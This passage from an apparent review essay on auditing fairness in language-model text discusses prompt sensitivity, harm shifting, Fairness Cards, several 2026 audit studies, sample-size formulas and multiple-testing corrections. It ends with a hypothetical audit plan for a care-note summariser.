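| Story | 21.0% | 23.0% | 18.5% | 13.5% |
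| Account of a workplace incident | 4.0% | 13.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Memo from human resources (HR) | 0.5% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

Every group was flagged with the story prompts and none with the HR memos. An auditor who used only one of them could have published a correct result without learning that the other gave the opposite one.

The experiment is less damning than it appears. Stories had more room for the counted words, at about 130 words against about 100 for the other texts, and a story may mention a quiet office without stereotyping anyone. The 5% threshold also measures how often the words occur, not how much groups differ. The gap between the highest and lowest group is 9.5 points for stories but 11.5 for workplace incidents, so the incidents are worse by that measure. The HR pass is also uncertain, because each percentage comes from only 200 texts. The 4% for Muslim men represents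 eight texts, and the true rate could easily be above 5%.

Bouchard's approach also explains part of the contradiction. Someone buying software to write HR memos has little reason to care about stories, so it can be right to judge each use separately. But the job profiles and HR memos are both plausible tests of a hiring tool, and the group that fares worst is different in each. Christian men have the highest rate in the profiles and the lowest in the memos.

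The choice of component matters even within one kind of prompt. The HR memos passed the test for stereotype words, but they had the largest gap in the use of titles such as "Mr" and "Ms", which an audit of stereotype words alone would miss. A title appeared in 37.5% of memos about Christian men, compared with 13.5% to 17% for the other groups. That may reflect greater respect or just a tendency to name the invented applicant.

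### The same models, three different findings

The format of a decision can also change an audit's conclusion. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) is the study of charitable aid whose results Vohra and Ravikiran tried to reproduce in other fields. It gave 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, requests for help with medical bills, rent or education, each with a name that suggested the person's race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests, or divided $10,000 among them.

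Lukk presented the groups of requests in two ways. In a transparent prompt, the requests were identical except for the names, so the purpose of the test was obvious. In a disguised prompt, the people also had different stories. Lukk rotated names and stories across the prompts to separate their effects.

| Format | Result |
|---|---|
| Rating one request | Black, Hispanic and Asian people scored 0.05 to 0.09 points higher than white people |
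| Ranking several | Asian people placed 0.067 positions lower than white people, with no difference for Black people |
| Dividing money, transparent | The typical model gave everyone the same amount |
| Dividing money, disguised | Equal splits fell to 2% of prompts for race and 28% for gender |

Depending on the format, an auditor could report that these models favour minorities, disadvantage some of them or treat everyone alike. The average gap between white people and other groups was $36 in transparent prompts and $121 in disguised ones.

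All these effects are small. Lukk's overall bias scores, which use the same scale as Cohen's d, range from 0.03 to 0.08. The dollar gaps of $36 and $121 are also small compared with the $469 more that people received when their need had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than when their own choices had caused it. Some of the rise from $36 to $121 may be noise. Both figures average the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random variation increases them, and amounts vary more when the stories differ.

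Lukk suggests that the models may detect that a transparent prompt is a test, but also that an equal split may be the right answer when two requests differ only in the name. Either way, an audit with transparent prompts provides little evidence about what happens when real applicants have different stories.

### Flattering choices and displaced harm

When several tests are reasonable, a vendor can run them all and publish the best result. Suppose a model's true score is exactly at the limit, so it passes any one test half the time. A vendor that runs four independent tests has a 1 − 0.5⁴ = 94% chance of passing at least one. An honest team can also produce a misleadingly good result if it keeps adjusting a test until the results "look sensible".

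A second risk arises when a developer fixes the part of the text that the audit measures. In an invented example, an audit finds that summaries about women sound more positive, and the developer tells the model to leave out distressing details.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in positive sentences | 12 points | 1 point |
| Falls missing, men | 10% | 22% |
| Falls missing, women | 28% | 51% |
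| Gap in missing falls | 18 points | 29 points |

An audit of sentiment alone would record a success, even though the summaries have become less useful for everyone and the gap in omissions has grown. Vladimirova and colleagues call this harm shifting. Harm can also shift into refusals, which Khorramrouz and Levy found that models do not apply equally to all groups. Vladimirova and colleagues also describe a shift from faults in representation to faults in factual content, which happened when developers of image generators tried to make the pictures more diverse and got historically false ones, such as racially diverse Vikings.

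The remedy is to measure the components that a fix could plausibly affect, before and after the change. An instruction to leave out distressing details can obviously make a text less complete, so the developer should have counted the falls that were left out.

### Fairness Cards

Vladimirova and colleagues propose that anyone who compares or releases a generative model, or claims to have made one fairer, should publish an eight-field Fairness Card. The researchers filled one in for their own audit.

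| Field | What it should state | Entry for the Qwen audit |
|---|---|---|
| Model and system | Version, date, and differences between the bare model and the product | Qwen2.5-7B without a product's extra filters |
| Intended use | Users, risky settings and excluded uses | Illustrates sensitivity to prompts; excludes hiring and credit |
| Scope of harm | Which harms count, and from whose perspective | Stereotypes, demeaning words, titles and refusals; excludes later decisions |
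| Groups | Characteristics, how the prompts signal them, and their combinations | Four combinations of gender and religion, stated in the prompt |
| Protocol | Prompts, sampling settings and treatment of refusals | 320 prompts; refusals stay in the results |
| Measures and decision rules | Scorers, limits and reasons for the limits | Published word lists; 5% limit in any kind of prompt |
| Mitigations and trade-offs | Fixes, and the new faults they may cause | No entry |
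| Monitoring | Checks after release and plans for updates | No entry |

The two empty fields are acceptable here because academic papers need only a shorter card. But the researchers' sample card for an imaginary commercial chatbot also has no entries for mitigations or monitoring, which they require for commercial products. The missing mitigations entry is unfortunate because that is the field that would reveal harm shifting.

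Vladimirova and colleagues answer several objections, including that unfairness may come mainly from training data and the way companies deploy models, so effort should go there. They reply that nobody can tell whether better data has helped without a test whose details are public. This is a convincing argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that eight fields are the right form for it.

Critics might also fear that companies will fill in the card, claim to be objective and carry on as before. If they do, readers can still see the assumptions and dispute them, because the card standardises what auditors disclose and leaves the definition of fairness open. This helps more with hidden assumptions than with selective reporting. If a card lists four kinds of prompt, readers can't tell whether the auditor tried ten. The researchers admit that people can game the cards, and they ask auditors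 to register their limits in advance or justify them, to report the worst result for any group, and to keep the same prompts from one version to the next. Registering the components and prompts in advance as well would do more to prevent selective reporting.

The researchers argue that local rules can't replace a universal report, even if fairness depends on the setting, because a hospital and a bank with different standards still need comparable evidence about how the model behaves. This fits well with Bouchard's framework, because the card can record the use case that justified the choice of measures.

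Ordinary safety training may not remove unfairness as a side effect, although some people expect it to. Training that improves the average answer can leave one group further behind, and stricter safety filters can increase refusals for some groups. Vladimirova and colleagues agree with others that all tests of generative models are sensitive to wording, but argue that the problem is more serious in a fairness audit, where a small change can turn a verdict of "equal" into "unequal". They would consider the cards less urgent if large studies found that verdicts stayed the same across prompts and scorers and that refusals did not differ by group.

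### When a partial audit supports a limited claim

A partial audit can support a limited claim, for example that one version of a model omitted recorded falls about equally often for men and women, with a gap of at most 4 points, in 2,000 summaries of English care notes. That finding would not be enough to conclude that the summariser is fair.

The narrower claim holds only if the prompts come from the actual use and the result still holds after reasonable changes to their wording and format. The auditor should choose the components, groups and limit before seeing any results, and publish every test, including those that went badly. The report should also give a reason for each component it leaves out. "The tool makes no decisions" is a good reason if true, while "We found no suitable judge" is honest but leaves the risk unmeasured.

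Some components are risky to leave out even when the audit is not about them. The auditor still has to report, for each group, how many notes the model refused to summarise. If the developer has changed the model to reduce one disparity, the audit also has to cover the places where that change could have shifted the harm.

The claim also stops applying when the use changes. If the care managers start asking the same model to rank patients for home visits, the audit does not cover those rankings.

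## What would a complete audit of generated text require?

A complete audit covers every component and condition in its declared scope. The scope specifies the components of the text, the prompts, the groups, the users who send the prompts, and the settings, such as the model version and text length. For the care summariser, an auditor might declare all six components, English care notes from one local authority, men and women, the social workers who use the tool, and one model version at its usual settings. An audit covering all of this would be complete without results for notes in French or for travel advice.

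The definition has a weakness, because a vendor could declare a scope of one component and one prompt and call the audit complete. Readers therefore have to compare the declared scope with how people use the tool. If care managers also use the summaries to look for signs of abuse, and the scope leaves that out, the audit is complete but inadequate for them.

### Why nobody can certify a model as fair in general

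Anthis and colleagues argue that, even with better measurement, nobody could certify a general-purpose language model as fair for every use. Such a certificate would avoid this problem.

One definition of fairness requires only that a system is not given the sensitive attribute. A lender can meet it by deleting the gender column from a table, but developers cannot delete gender or nationality from the text used to train a language model. In one published example, Alice finds a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. If her origin is removed, the reader can no longer guess that she went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

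Different uses can also require a model to treat the same personal information in opposite ways. A lender should usually ignore an applicant's gender, while a doctor may need to know a patient's sex or whether she is pregnant. Removing this information to make a model fairer at lending could make it worse at medicine. The number of groups also makes a complete audit difficult. Five attributes with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combined groups, and each use may call for a different set of attributes.

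Two systems that are fair separately can also be unfair when connected. Suppose a summariser describes male patients as "unable to bathe alone" and says female patients "need help to bathe". An auditor who compares meanings would pass it. A second model, which ranks patients for home visits, also passes because it gives identical summaries the same rank whatever the patient's name. But if the second model treats "unable" as more urgent than "need help", men will get visits first when the two are used together.

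Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof, that someone may devise a definition of fairness that avoids these problems, and that they have not measured how far a model could satisfy the existing definitions. Their argument is still convincing against a general certificate, but it is much weaker against a limited finding, such as that one summariser omitted critical facts at about the same rate for men and women in one authority's notes. That finding doesn't require the model to be unaware of gender or to suit every use. They themselves recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, and they ask developers to share data on how people use their models, which outside auditors need in order to choose realistic prompts.

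The problem of connected systems still applies to a limited audit. If another program or a person acts on the summaries, the audit should cover that step.

### Three lists of what to measure

An auditor can use a theory to decide what to measure. *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models* (Korver, Mostagir and Reda, 2026) uses the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's account of rational communication. According to Habermas, a speaker implicitly claims that a statement is true, sincerely meant and consistent with shared norms. He contrasts rational communication with strategic action, an attempt to influence people by means other than reasons.

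| Idea in Habermas | Dimension of the audit | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Truthfulness | 259 questions about politically relevant misconceptions |
| Sincerity | Effectiveness of alignment | A political questionnaire, and ratings of the model's stated opinions by three LLM judges |
| Rightness | Fairness | Anger and toxicity towards politicians; sentiment towards ordinary liberals and conservatives |
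| Strategic action | Persuasiveness | Change in people's agreement with a policy after they read the model's argument |

The audit concerns models deliberately made partisan, for example to write campaign material. Korver and colleagues told seven models to act as a left-wing or right-wing person, and also tested versions of two of them trained further on partisan text. To measure fairness towards ordinary people, they described 40 invented Americans twice, once as liberal and once as conservative, and had the model continue each description. A group's sentiment score is the share of positive continuations minus the share of negative ones, all multiplied by ten. GPT-4.1's continuations scored 0.37 points higher for liberals than for conservatives when it had no political role, and 3.25 points higher when it played a left-wing person. When it played a right-wing person, they scored 3.38 points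 higher for conservatives.

The versions with extra training were less biased towards individuals, but they were also less accurate. Mistral 7B's accuracy on logic questions fell from 51% to 27% after right-wing training, close to the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Every model was weak on at least one dimension.

Korver and colleagues also report that stronger alignment is associated with more bias and less truthfulness. But their alignment score runs from left to right, so a higher score means that a model is more conservative, not more strongly aligned. The correlations show that, unsurprisingly, left-wing versions favoured liberals and right-wing versions favoured conservatives. They also show that right-wing versions did worse on sensitive factual questions. The measures of anger and toxicity are also rough. LLM judges' toxicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.51 with people's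 ratings, and an older classifier's ratings had no correlation with them.

A theory gives a reason for each dimension but doesn't guarantee that the list is complete. None of these four covers omissions or refusals. An audit of the text alone cannot measure persuasiveness, because persuasiveness is an effect on readers. Each dimension is tested with its own prompts, so the audit cannot show whether the same answer was both truthful and unfair.

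Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, took a different approach and measured a single property, political leaning, in four ways:

- whether a model's vocabulary is closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, based on 1,000 characteristic two-word terms for each party
- whether its policy recommendations are left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning
- how positively it writes about 290 politicians, judges and journalists
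- how it answers three political questionnaires

All 20 chatbots he tested, which date from 2024 or earlier, leaned left overall. To rank them, he converted each chatbot's four results to z-scores, which measure distance from the average chatbot in standard deviations, and averaged them.

Agreement between several measures makes a conclusion about political leaning more believable, but the measures in Rozado's study are not fully independent. Three of them use the same texts, and GPT-4o mini labelled the texts for two. The average is also harder to interpret than the individual measures. A z-score of zero means that a model is typical of those tested, not that it is politically neutral, so adding a few very conservative models would change every score. Averaging also hides disagreement between measures. For example, models without chatbot training scored near the centre on the questionnaires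 but slightly left on the other three measures. Rozado admits that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

Both studies mostly hold the user constant. Abeliuk and colleagues, whose results for Chilean names appear above, propose an alternative called Situated Interaction Auditing. The auditor keeps the request the same and changes the signs of who is asking, such as a name, a dialect, a writing style, or a statement like "I go to church". This matters more when chatbots remember earlier conversations, because a user who mentions her religion once may get different answers for months.

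The framework has five groups of outcomes. The Chilean study scored three of them: language quality, stance and framing, and content coverage. The other two are whether the facts change depending on who the user is, and whether numerical advice, such as a suggested salary, does. Coverage was difficult to score; the LLM judge's helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings.

Auditors cannot separate gender from class or ethnicity using names alone, so Abeliuk and colleagues recommend combining names with other signs of identity. They also note that using the same request for everyone isolates the effect of the name but is less realistic, because real users from different backgrounds phrase the same request differently.

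The social worker is the person asking the care summariser for a summary. An audit that changes only the patient's name would miss a model that writes worse summaries when the notes are written by someone who speaks English as a second language.

### Fixing the protocol before seeing results

An auditor with a long list of measures can still report only the flattering ones. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, try to prevent this with a protocol for testing how models treat Iraq's regional and religious communities. They published their hypotheses, measures, exclusion rules and statistical corrections in October 2026, before running any model, so they have no results about models yet.

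The protocol combines three subject areas with five forms of bias, which gives 15 combinations to test. It covers 11 and explains why it leaves out each of the other four. For example, a test for sectarian stereotypes would require writing such stereotypes down, and no neutral source could settle the answers. The protocol also postpones testing omissions and decisions. A hypothesis counts as supported for a model only if the result appears in two complete runs. A report of "no evidence of an effect" must state the smallest effect that the test could have detected.

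The first review examined 58 draft prompts in 25 groups, where a group is a template and its variants. An automated audit had already checked their structure. Alseelawi then read them with a checklist and accepted only one group. He found problems that the program had missed:

- Three prompts gave away what the test was measuring, for example by asking for "the same depth and style". A model that followed this instruction would appear fair whatever it normally does.
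- Five groups had versions in Iraqi dialect that turned out to be empty placeholders. The records implied that 20% of the groups covered dialect, but the true figure was zero.
- All three pairs of prompts about refusals had the same theme, an outsider asking about a community's internal disputes.

The authors wrote these drafts before finishing their own guidelines, so many failures were likely. The review was only partly repeatable. Aljumaily reviewed the same prompts independently and accepted four groups. The two reviewers reached the same verdict on 19 of the 25 groups, but Cohen's kappa was −0.06, because both failed nearly every group and would often have agreed by chance. They agreed perfectly on several structural checks, such as whether a dialect version was missing, and much less on whether a prompt sounded natural.

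Publishing the protocol first would not have corrected any of these flaws. Committing to a badly worded prompt early doesn't improve it, so the human review has to come before the commitment. Registration also doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Both authors disclose that they belong to the team building Iraq's national language model, and they promise to mark any system in which they have a role.

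| Proposal | What the auditor varies | Scored | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korver and colleagues | The model's political role | Facts, evaluation, answers to a questionnaire | Omissions, refusals |
| Rozado | The model and the topic | Word choice, evaluation, policy views, answers to questionnaires | Facts, omissions, refusals |
| Abeliuk and colleagues | The user | Framing, evaluation, coverage | Refusals; facts and numerical advice so far |
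| Alseelawi and Aljumaily | The group and the dialect | Tone and depth, stereotyped choices, refusals, names for events | Omissions, decisions about people |

Together, the four proposals address all six components, but they use different prompts, models and groups, so an auditor cannot combine their results into a complete audit of any one system.

### Covering the prompts

An auditor can't test every prompt and so has to choose a sample. *BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026), the revised version of a study of stereotypes, measured how much that choice matters. The researchers had already collected eight models' answers to 200 statements, each presented in 360 templates. The templates were grouped into 18 conditions, such as a particular task or assigned role. Each model's reference score was its average over all 72,000 combinations of statement and template, with the conditions weighted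 equally.

They then pretended that an auditor could afford only 200 responses per model, and drew 10,000 samples of each kind.

| How the auditor spends 200 responses | Average error | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| All on one template | 10.63 points | 20.6% |
| At random over all combinations | 1.86 points | 4.8% |
| Stratified, with 11 or 12 in each condition | 1.75 points | 5.5% |

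A simple formula explains most of the difference. Suppose that the score varies between templates with variance σ_t², that individual responses vary with variance σ_r², and that the auditor spreads n responses evenly over K templates. The variance of the audit's error is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{n}$$

Collecting more responses shrinks only the second term. An auditor who sends 20,000 prompts from one template gets a very precise measurement of that template only. In the experiment, spreading the same 200 responses across 4 conditions reduced the error to 6.28 points, and spreading them across 9 reduced it to 3.80.

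Stratified sampling had little advantage over random sampling here and was slightly worse at ranking the models. It would help more if an important condition were rare, because a random sample might contain almost no examples of it.

The reference score is not the true level of bias, because it gives every condition equal weight and real users may almost never ask a model to answer as a military expert. The samples also came from the same 72,000 combinations as the reference, so the experiment doesn't show how well 200 responses would predict the score on new kinds of prompt. For the care summariser, the auditor should sample real prompts from social workers and use the same sample for men and women.

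A random sample can easily miss a rare but serious fault. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches for such faults.

1. A language model writes realistic questions that mention a sex, race or religion, such as a request for advice from a male or female company founder.
2. The target model answers each version three times.
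3. An LLM judge compares the answers and scores the question.
4. The program keeps the best questions, rewrites or replaces others, and moves its effort towards topics that have produced bias.

The score, which the researchers call fitness, is

$$F = B\left(1-\frac{R}{5}\right)\left(1-\frac{A}{5}\right)\left(1-\frac{X}{2}\right)$$

B, R and A are each rated from 1 to 5. B is the strength of the bias, R is how relevant the group is to a good answer, and A is how openly the answer discusses the bias. X is 1 if the difference comes from a refusal and 0 otherwise. A question counts as a success if it scores at least 1.8. If R and A are both 1, a bias of 3 scores 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.92 and passes, while a bias of 2 scores 1.28 and fails. If the difference comes entirely from a refusal, the highest possible score is 1.6, so the search discards the question however unfair the refusal is.

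Staab and colleagues ran the search on five smaller models and checked the results by hand, which left about 400 questions. They used this benchmark, called CAB, to test nine other models from 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 showed the least bias, and Grok 4 and Qwen3-235B the most. For example, when a founder asked for an email proposing a fair division of shares among three people, Grok 4 suggested 40% for the founder if he was a man and an equal third if she was a woman. Fitness fell by about 40% on average when names replaced explicit mentions of a group.

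More than 65% of the questions about sex drew a biased answer from at least one of the nine models. This figure doesn't estimate how often users get biased answers, because the program kept only questions that had elicited bias. If 50 of 10,000 real questions elicit bias, the rate is 0.5%, but a search that kept only 40 of those 50 would produce a benchmark with a rate of 100%. Counting a question when any one of the nine models gives a biased answer raises the figure further.

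CAB's scores are still useful for comparing models on the same difficult questions, and its examples show developers what to fix. An audit meant to produce both a rate and a list of faults needs a random sample for the rate and a search for the faults, and should report the two results separately. The search is cheap. Building CAB cost about $150 for each of the three characteristics, and testing another model costs about $8 per characteristic.

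### How many responses, and how many tests?

Suppose that a model leaves out a critical fact in 10% of its summaries about men, and the auditor wants to detect a rate of 15% for women. The auditor chooses a 5% risk of a false alarm when the rates are equal, and an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of summaries needed for each group is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

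where the z values come from the normal distribution: 1.96 for a two-sided 5% risk and 0.84 for 80% power. This gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.0900+0.1275)}{0.05^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2175}{0.0025} \approx 680$$

Halving the difference the auditor wants to detect roughly quadruples the number of responses needed. The total also multiplies with the scope of the audit. Ten uses, 20 groups, three kinds of user and five settings give 3,000 combinations, which would require about two million responses at 680 each.

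Counterfactual pairs can reduce the number, because both summaries come from the same notes. If ψ is the share of pairs in which only one summary has the omission, and δ is the difference between the two rates, the number of pairs is about

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{\psi}+z_\beta\sqrt{\psi-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

If the woman's summary alone omits the fact in 8.5% of pairs and the man's alone omits it in 3.5%, then the share of pairs with exactly one omission (ψ) is 0.12, the difference in omission rates (δ) is 0.05, and the auditor needs about 375 pairs. If the two summaries are no more alike than summaries of different notes, ψ is 0.22 and pairing no longer reduces the sample needed.

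Repeating the same prompt helps less than adding new ones. If the auditor collects m summaries of each set of notes and their results have a correlation of ρ, the number of summaries needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten summaries per set and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so 680 independent summaries become about 2,500. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an extreme case with about two billion data points, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant. Its statistical tests therefore use one average score for each entity, such as a person or organisation.

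The number of tests matters as well. An audit that scores six components for four pairs of groups makes 24 comparisons. If the model treats everyone alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{24} = 1-0.292 \approx 0.71$$

or 71%. Three corrections are common. Bonferroni's divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.05/24 = 0.0021. Holm's starts with the smallest p-value and compares it with 0.05/24, the next with 0.05/23, and so on until one fails. Both keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even if the tests are related, and Holm's never finds fewer differences than Bonferroni's. The Benjamini–Hochberg method has a looser aim, which is to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported differences below 5%. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most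 0.05k/24, and reports the k smallest.

Suppose the three smallest of 24 p-values are 0.0010, 0.0021 and 0.0060, and the other 21 are above 0.05. Only the first is significant under Bonferroni, whose limit is 0.05/24 = 0.00208. The first two are significant under Holm, because 0.0021 is below 0.05/23 = 0.00217. All three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.0060 is below 3 × 0.05/24 = 0.00625. An auditor should choose the method before seeing the results, because the choice can change the verdict.

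In the hiring test by Vohra and Ravikiran, the small advantage for Black applicants would have counted as significant by itself, with an uncorrected 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092 points, but it was not significant after correction.

Correcting for multiple tests also requires more responses. Bonferroni's limit for 24 tests raises the first z value from 1.96 to 3.08 and the number of summaries needed per group from 680 to about 1,340. Arcuschin and colleagues had 1,000 to 2,000 pairs for a typical test and a corrected limit of about 0.001. With 80% power, they could detect effects of about 4 to 5 points, but the effects they reported averaged 3.4, so their method could easily have missed others of that size. The 95% intervals for 17 of their 52 reported effects also included zero, so those findings need repeating.

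### A plan for the care summariser

This hypothetical plan builds on Rickman's method of swapping the gender in real care records. Its declared scope is one version of the model, one local authority's English notes, and patients described as men or women. The auditor takes 700 sets of notes and makes four versions of each: one with "Mr", one with "Mrs", one with "Ms", and a reworded "Mr" version as the control. The auditor excludes notes that make no sense after a swap from the pairs and reports how many there were.

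Auditors randomly assign each set of notes a prompt and a length setting from those that social workers use, and keep both the same for all four versions of the set. This spreads the 2,800 summaries across real conditions of use without testing every combination.

| Component | What the auditor measures | Scorer | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual content | Claims that the notes contradict or do not support | LLM judge, one claim at a time | Whether an error could affect care |
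| Evaluation | Praise and criticism of the person, by type | LLM judge | Whether "copes well despite her illness" is praise or patronising |
| Framing | Who acts in the sentence; wording that makes problems sound trivial | Word searches and an LLM judge | Which wording would mislead a care manager |
| Omission | Summaries that leave out at least one critical fact | LLM judge with a closed question for each fact | Which facts are critical |
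| Decision | Recommendations in the summaries; visits that care managers allocate after reading them | Word search, and an experiment with managers | Who needed the visit most |
| Refusal | Notes for which the model gives no usable summary | Program, with people checking a sample | Whether a vague or partial summary counts |

Before the model writes anything, two care professionals mark the critical facts in a version of the notes without names or pronouns, so that their assumptions about men and women have less influence. A reviewer who did not write the prompts also checks them for the kinds of flaw found in *Qistas*.

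The main analysis compares "Mr" with "Mrs" and "Mr" with "Ms" on every component except the decision, which makes ten tests. Holm's strictest limit is then 0.005. At that limit, the formula for pairs gives about 640 sets of notes for omissions if ψ is 0.12, so 700 are enough. If ψ is 0.22, it gives about 1,170. A pilot with 100 sets would show which value of ψ is more realistic.

These numbers hold only if the judge makes no errors. With the separate checks that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes, a true gap of 5 points would appear as about 1.1 points, and 700 pairs would be far too few to detect it. The auditor therefore has to measure the judge's errors before choosing the sample size. If the judge misses too many omissions, people have to read the summaries instead.

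Human time is the main expense. If marking the critical facts takes six minutes for each set of notes, two people need 140 hours in total. Suppose two raters also check the judge's work on factual content, evaluation, framing and omission in 200 summaries for each of "Mr", "Mrs" and "Ms". That makes 4,800 judgements, which would take 192 hours at 25 judgements an hour, the rate that Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume for their own raters.

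Some checks are too small or too open-ended for a formal test, and the report should label them as exploratory. The auditor can rewrite 200 sets of notes in the style of a second-language speaker and compare the summaries with those of the originals. The auditor can also use a search like the one behind CAB to find notes that produce unusually large differences, and can examine a sample of unaltered notes about real men and women to see whether social workers record different things about them.

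To test how the summaries affect decisions, the auditor gives care managers sets of summaries and a limited number of visits to allocate. Each manager sees only one version of any patient, because seeing both would reveal the purpose of the test. If men receive more visits than women with the same needs, the managers' own bias may be responsible, so another group of managers should make the same allocation from the full notes. The difference between the two groups' gender gaps estimates how much bias the summaries add.

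The calculations also don't determine how large a gap is acceptable. If the authority summarises the notes of 2,000 women a year, a gap of 5 points means that about 100 more women will have a care manager who does not read a critical fact. Care managers, older people and their families should help set that limit before the auditor generates the first summary.
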